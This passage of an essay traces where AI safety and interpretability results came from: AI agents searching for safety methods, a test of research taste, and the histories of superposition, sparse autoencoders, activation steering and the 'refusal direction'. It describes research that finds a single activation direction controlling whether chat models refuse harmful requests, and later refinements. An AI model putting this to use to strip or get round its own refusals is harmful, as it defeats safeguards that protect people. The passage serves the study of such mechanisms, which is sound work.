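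Each method was scored by measuring how much of the gap to perfect performance it closed on each of three to five tests, then taking the geometric mean. With two tests, for example, closing 90% of the gap on one and 40% on the other would give a score of √(0.9 × 0.4), or 60%. If a method failed to improve on just one test, its score would be zero. The researchers rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

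They also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and the ideas covered seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The best methods also improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

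The comparison favored the agents. Their best method was chosen from roughly 150 attempts, while each problem had about four human ideas, which the people who proposed them could not revise. If the ideas on both sides had been equally good and only luck separated them, the best of the 154 would still have come from the agents 97% of the time. The agents usually took the lead long before their time ran out, so luck may not be the whole explanation. But the result doesn't show that a typical AI idea was better than a typical human one.

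A second comparison is more informative about the value of ideas. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two sets did about equally well. Originality didn't seem to matter much either. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods were variations on one published approach. When the researchers stopped the agents from reading one another's results, the score on that problem fell from 23% to 17%, and removing the literature review lowered the score by almost nine points. Each of these conditions was run only once, so the numbers are only suggestive, but they are what one would expect if researchers stack, in Soares's sense, on problems of this kind.

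Somebody still had to decide that these ten failures mattered and build tests for them. In the same month, Baig, Joren and Benton tested a skill closer to that in *TASTE*, judging whether a research proposal is worth pursuing. They had a model write 135 proposals and asked ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher confidently scored at least two points apart.

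Baig and colleagues estimated that other experienced researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the rest did no better than chance. With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing.

The researchers' disagreements may be the more important finding. Before discussion, their preferences matched their colleagues' just 53% of the time, and the 77% applies only to pairs chosen because someone felt strongly about them. This disagreement makes Yudkowsky's complaint that the field can't recognise progress look more reasonable. A large group can try many approaches to a well-defined problem and use tests to choose the best, but extra proposals for an ill-defined problem are much less useful if nobody can agree on which to pursue.

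A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the humans nor the model had a fair chance, because the humans spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the model could not search the web. More time might well produce more agreement. But agreement with experienced researchers is an odd standard for the genius view, since on that view the most valuable researchers are those who are right when their colleagues are wrong.

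## Where did the main interpretability results come from?

RLHF needed dozens of paid labellers, and Constitutional AI needed a model that few organisations could train. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, can be much cheaper. Several of its best-known experiments used tiny networks or models that anyone can download, so people outside the large laboratories had a fair chance of making these discoveries first.

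### Circuits and superposition

In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI began publishing the Circuits thread, a series of articles on reverse-engineering trained neural networks. They studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Many of its neurons, the units that make up a network, respond to a recognisable feature of a picture, such as a curve or a dog's snout. A circuit is a set of features and the connections between them. The network recognises a car, for example, partly by finding windows above wheels. But some neurons respond to unrelated things. One responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, so its activity alone doesn't show which is in the picture.

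A possible explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. By 2022 Olah had moved to Anthropic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated superposition there in very small networks. Each network compresses a list of feature values, x, into a shorter list, Wx, and then tries to recover the original:

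x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

W is a table of numbers that the network learns, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, b is a list of learned adjustments, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.

Suppose there are three features and only two dimensions. The network can give each feature an arrow of length 1, with the arrows 120° apart, so any two have a dot product of −0.5 (the cosine of 120°). If only the first feature is present, with a value of 1, then WᵀWx is (1, −0.5, −0.5). With b at zero, ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, and the network recovers (1, 0, 0) exactly. If the first two features are both present with a value of 1, WᵀWx is (0.5, 0.5, −1), and the network recovers each of them at only half strength.

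Overlap therefore helps when features rarely occur together. If each feature is present 5% of the time, independently, two or more of the three occur together only 0.7% of the time. A network that gave two features a dimension each and ignored the third would be wrong 5% of the time. As this reasoning predicts, the trained networks kept the most important features and dropped the rest when features were common, and packed in more of them as they became rarer.

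"Toy Models of Superposition" has 16 authors, but two of them were enough to show that superposition happens, and a larger group worked out the theory in conversation. According to the paper's contribution statement, Olah suggested the toy model and wrote most of the draft, and Nelson Elhage ran the experiments that established the basic result. Martin Wattenberg introduced a version of the model that allows exact calculations, and Elhage and Nicholas Schiefer discovered that the overlapping features arrange themselves into regular geometric shapes. Jared Kaplan and Wattenberg independently noticed that two features in one dimension was the simplest case worth studying.

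Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI used their own code to reproduce many of the results from an early draft of the paper, and the two at OpenAI found them "surprisingly easy to replicate". Tom McGrath of DeepMind also solved the two-feature case exactly and found a solution that the original team hadn't known was possible. This shows that several other groups had the skills and the interest to do this kind of work, though none of it counts as independent discovery, because these researchers already knew what to look for.

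Elhage and colleagues traced the idea to earlier work by Sanjeev Arora's group, who had suggested that the vector representing an ambiguous word is a sum of vectors for its separate meanings. The mathematics resembles compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are zero. Sparse coding, which neuroscientists and computer scientists had studied for decades, covers the harder case in which nobody knows the underlying directions in advance. Elhage and colleagues added a demonstration in networks whose true features they knew because they had invented those features themselves.

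Someone else could probably have run the same experiment within a year or two, because so much groundwork was available. It is less clear who else would have started the circuits programme, which made superposition look like an urgent problem.

### Three groups, one method

*Toy Models of Superposition* suggested several ways to deal with overlapping features, including searching a trained network's activations for them. A sparse autoencoder, a small second network, does this by turning each list of activations into a longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then approximately rebuilding the original activations from that list. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activations and a large sum of feature strengths.

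The second penalty matters because many combinations of features can produce the same activations. In the example above, the first feature at strength 1 gives the same result as the first feature at strength 2 plus each of the other two at strength 1, because the extra arrows cancel out. The total strength is 1 in the first case and 4 in the second, so the penalty favours the first, simpler explanation.

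Three groups took up this method in about a year. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture, an AI safety company, posted a report in late 2022. Their autoencoder recovered features almost identical to the true ones in synthetic data. Their results on a small language model were inconclusive, and they suspected that their autoencoders were too small or needed more training.

In September 2023 Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart, Logan Riggs, Robert Huben and Sharkey published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, in which they got the method working on real language models. Riggs and Huben had grants, and, according to the acknowledgments, MATS "greatly helped" Cunningham. The cloud company CoreWeave donated the computing power through EleutherAI, a non-profit research group.

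Anthropic's version, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), appeared on 4 October. It studied a small language model with a layer of 512 neurons, one of which responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team trained autoencoders on 8 billion sets of activations and extracted up to 131,072 features, many of them much easier to interpret than the neurons.

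These groups were only partly independent. Sharkey co-wrote both the Conjecture report and the September paper. Bricken and colleagues wrote that others had "independently investigated" the method in response to *Toy Models of Superposition*, and called their own approach similar to Sharkey's. They first tried to build networks without superposition, then tried several classic sparse coding algorithms, and finally settled on the simpler autoencoder. Earlier researchers had also used a sparse autoencoder to find interpretable features in word vectors. All three groups started from the account of the problem that Olah's team published in 2022, but once that was available, no single person was indispensable to this solution.

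A laboratory had the advantage in scaling up. Bricken and colleagues found that more training data made features sharper, and they had to work out how to revive parts of the autoencoder that stopped responding during training. Their paper has 24 authors, five of them core contributors, while the September paper had five authors and used donated computing. Anthropic then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in a 2024 paper with 22 authors. They included two former outsiders, Cunningham and Adam Jermyn. Jermyn had been an independent researcher when he commented on *Toy Models of Superposition*.

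### The simplest thing to try

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activations while it runs. A MATS team led by Alex Turner developed it in January 2023 while studying a network that other researchers had trained to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When it was elsewhere in later tests, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner.

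*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* describes how the team ran the network on the same maze with and without the cheese, recorded one layer's activations each time, and subtracted the activations without cheese from those with it. If the layer had only two activations, (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the "cheese vector" would be (1, 1). The real one had 32,768 numbers. When the team subtracted it from the network's activations as the mouse moved around the maze, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese. Using random numbers of similar size instead made its behaviour incoherent.

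The team called this the "dumbest, easiest first approach". It was their first idea for editing the network, and they tried it on the first network they opened. The method later worked on nearly all of the related networks that ever detoured to reach cheese, so their choice of network wasn't especially lucky.

Turner, the mentor, had the idea, drawing on earlier work about a "truth vector" in language models. Ulisse Mini, one of the two MATS participants, built tools and devised a way to display the mouse's choices across a whole maze. The other, Peli Grietzer, analysed the data and suggested that the vector kept the network from detecting cheese at one location. That explained why a vector from one maze usually failed in another unless the cheese was in about the same place. Monte MacDiarmid, an independent researcher, contributed code.

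The team's next vector, which drew the mouse towards the top-right corner, was more of a joint effort. Turner had failed to find any further vectors in January, and Lisa Thiergart had also searched for this one. Turner found it after thinking for five minutes, using Grietzer's observation that the mouse was more likely to head for the corner when a path led all the way there.

After seeing the cheese vector work in only a few mazes, Turner gave a 60% chance that the technique would quickly change the values of language models. He briefly lowered this to 35% when other vectors failed. In May 2023 he and his colleagues reported that the technique worked on GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI language model. For example, adding a multiple of the difference between the model's activations for "Love" and "Hate" made its text more loving. One reader called this the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment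 they had seen. Another thought the team had adapted well-explored ideas to a new use.

Activation steering had precedents, and other teams were working on similar methods. Researchers had done arithmetic with word vectors since 2013, and by 2016 others were adding a "smile vector" to generated faces. In 2022 Nishant Subramani and colleagues steered a smaller GPT-2 model with added vectors, though they used an optimisation procedure to find each one. Alex Turner's team only had to subtract one prompt's activations from another's. Kenneth Li and colleagues published a related method for making models more truthful in June 2023, and that October *Representation Engineering*, by Andy Zou and colleagues, treated steering as a general approach. Turner later complained that people gave his team's work too little credit. He may be right about the citations, but with this much parallel work, others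 would have developed activation steering at about the same time without him.

### The refusal direction

Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that, in all 13 open models tested, one direction in the model's activations largely governed whether it refused.

Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso had worked on refusal under Nina Rimsky in SPAR, another programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, and Arditi continued the work at MATS under Neel Nanda and Wes Gurnee. The project began as a search for a refusal circuit. They found a rough outline of one but learned little from it, so Arditi proposed a fallback based on some of his partial results. He made the central discovery, and he and Obeso ran all the experiments in the first published version. Aaquib Syed had run some preliminary tests, and Nanda and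 Gurnee gave guidance and feedback.

Nanda has said he didn't at first think the paper was a big deal. He considered it standard wisdom that most concepts correspond to a single direction. The paper later received more than 400 citations, the most of any MATS paper he had supervised, and he concluded that he had been wrong.

Others thought the finding wasn't new. When the team posted a preview in April 2024, Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote *Representation Engineering* with Zou, passed on Zou's message that a section of their paper had shown "exactly this". Arditi's team replied that they had read that section carefully beforehand and concluded that their result was different. Rimsky, whose earlier attempt to steer refusal had left the model too incoherent to be useful, agreed that the new work went beyond both hers and *Representation Engineering*.

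The team apologised for leaving out the citation and added a section on related work. In it, they acknowledged that Zou and colleagues had already made a model refuse more often by strengthening a "harmfulness" direction, and explained which of their own results Zou's group had not reported. A reader who knew the whole team thought they had been careless about credit at first, but that the charge of duplication was wrong, which seems fair. Another group would probably have found the rest before long, since Zou's and Rimsky's work had come close the previous year.

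### Newcomers or their mentors?

MATS's role in the sparse autoencoder, steering and refusal results seems to support the many-researchers view, though the newcomers contributed differently to each. In the maze project, the mentor had the central idea, and the participants made it easier to test and understand. In the refusal project, the participant had the central idea, and his mentor underrated it. Cunningham's sparse autoencoder paper drew on a method that Sharkey had already tried.

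The refusal case is the best evidence that a newcomer can produce an important result. Nanda didn't foresee that the project would succeed, so his contribution can't have been recognizing its promise. He may instead have passed on unwritten knowledge, as Kidd thinks mentors do. If Nanda's circle took it for granted that most concepts correspond to a single direction, Arditi could absorb that assumption by working there, while many people outside the circle evidently found the result surprising.

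These newcomers probably weren't ordinary, though. MATS selects its participants, and Arditi had already worked on refusal before he joined Nanda's group. The successes are also unusual among MATS papers, which had averaged about 49 citations each by January 2026. The refusal paper alone accounted for roughly one in twenty of all citations to MATS papers. Citations could be this concentrated because a few participants were exceptional, or because many were competent and a few got lucky.

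Comparing MATS participants with similar applicants whom the programme narrowly rejected would help to separate talent from training. Measuring the mentors' contribution would also require comparing participants with similar newcomers who had less accomplished mentors. Contribution statements don't allow either comparison because they cover only successful projects. For now, the MATS cases support only the conclusion that selected newcomers working closely with experienced researchers can make discoveries their mentors would not have made alone.

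### How well have the results held up?

Being first matters less if a result turns out to be useless. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making two of Google's Gemma 2 models include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in their answers. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one gave zero overall. A separate test measured how well each method detected a concept in text.

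| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of retraining | 0.615 | Not tested |
| Difference vector, averaged over many examples | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |

Asking the model worked far better than either interpretability method. The difference vector was much better at detecting concepts than at producing them, so these directions may be more useful for monitoring a model than for controlling it. The autoencoders did poorly at both. Wu and colleagues thought this was partly because another model had written poor descriptions of what each feature meant. When they used labelled examples to choose the best feature for each concept, the detection score rose to 0.917, but steering didn't improve.

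Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, had more success by labelling features differently. They matched features to tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the best matches. Steering with these features came close to LoRA's score in *AxBench* but fell short of prompting. Part of the gain probably came from simpler concepts, since prompting scored higher on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen also described steering as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less attractive for a product than for research.

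The refusal result has also needed correction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two challenges from 2025. One group found families of directions that can control refusal. Another found that a model represents whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it, so a model tricked into complying may still represent the request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, although steering along any of them had much the same effect. The single direction was a useful simplification, and at least three other groups found what it had left out within two years.
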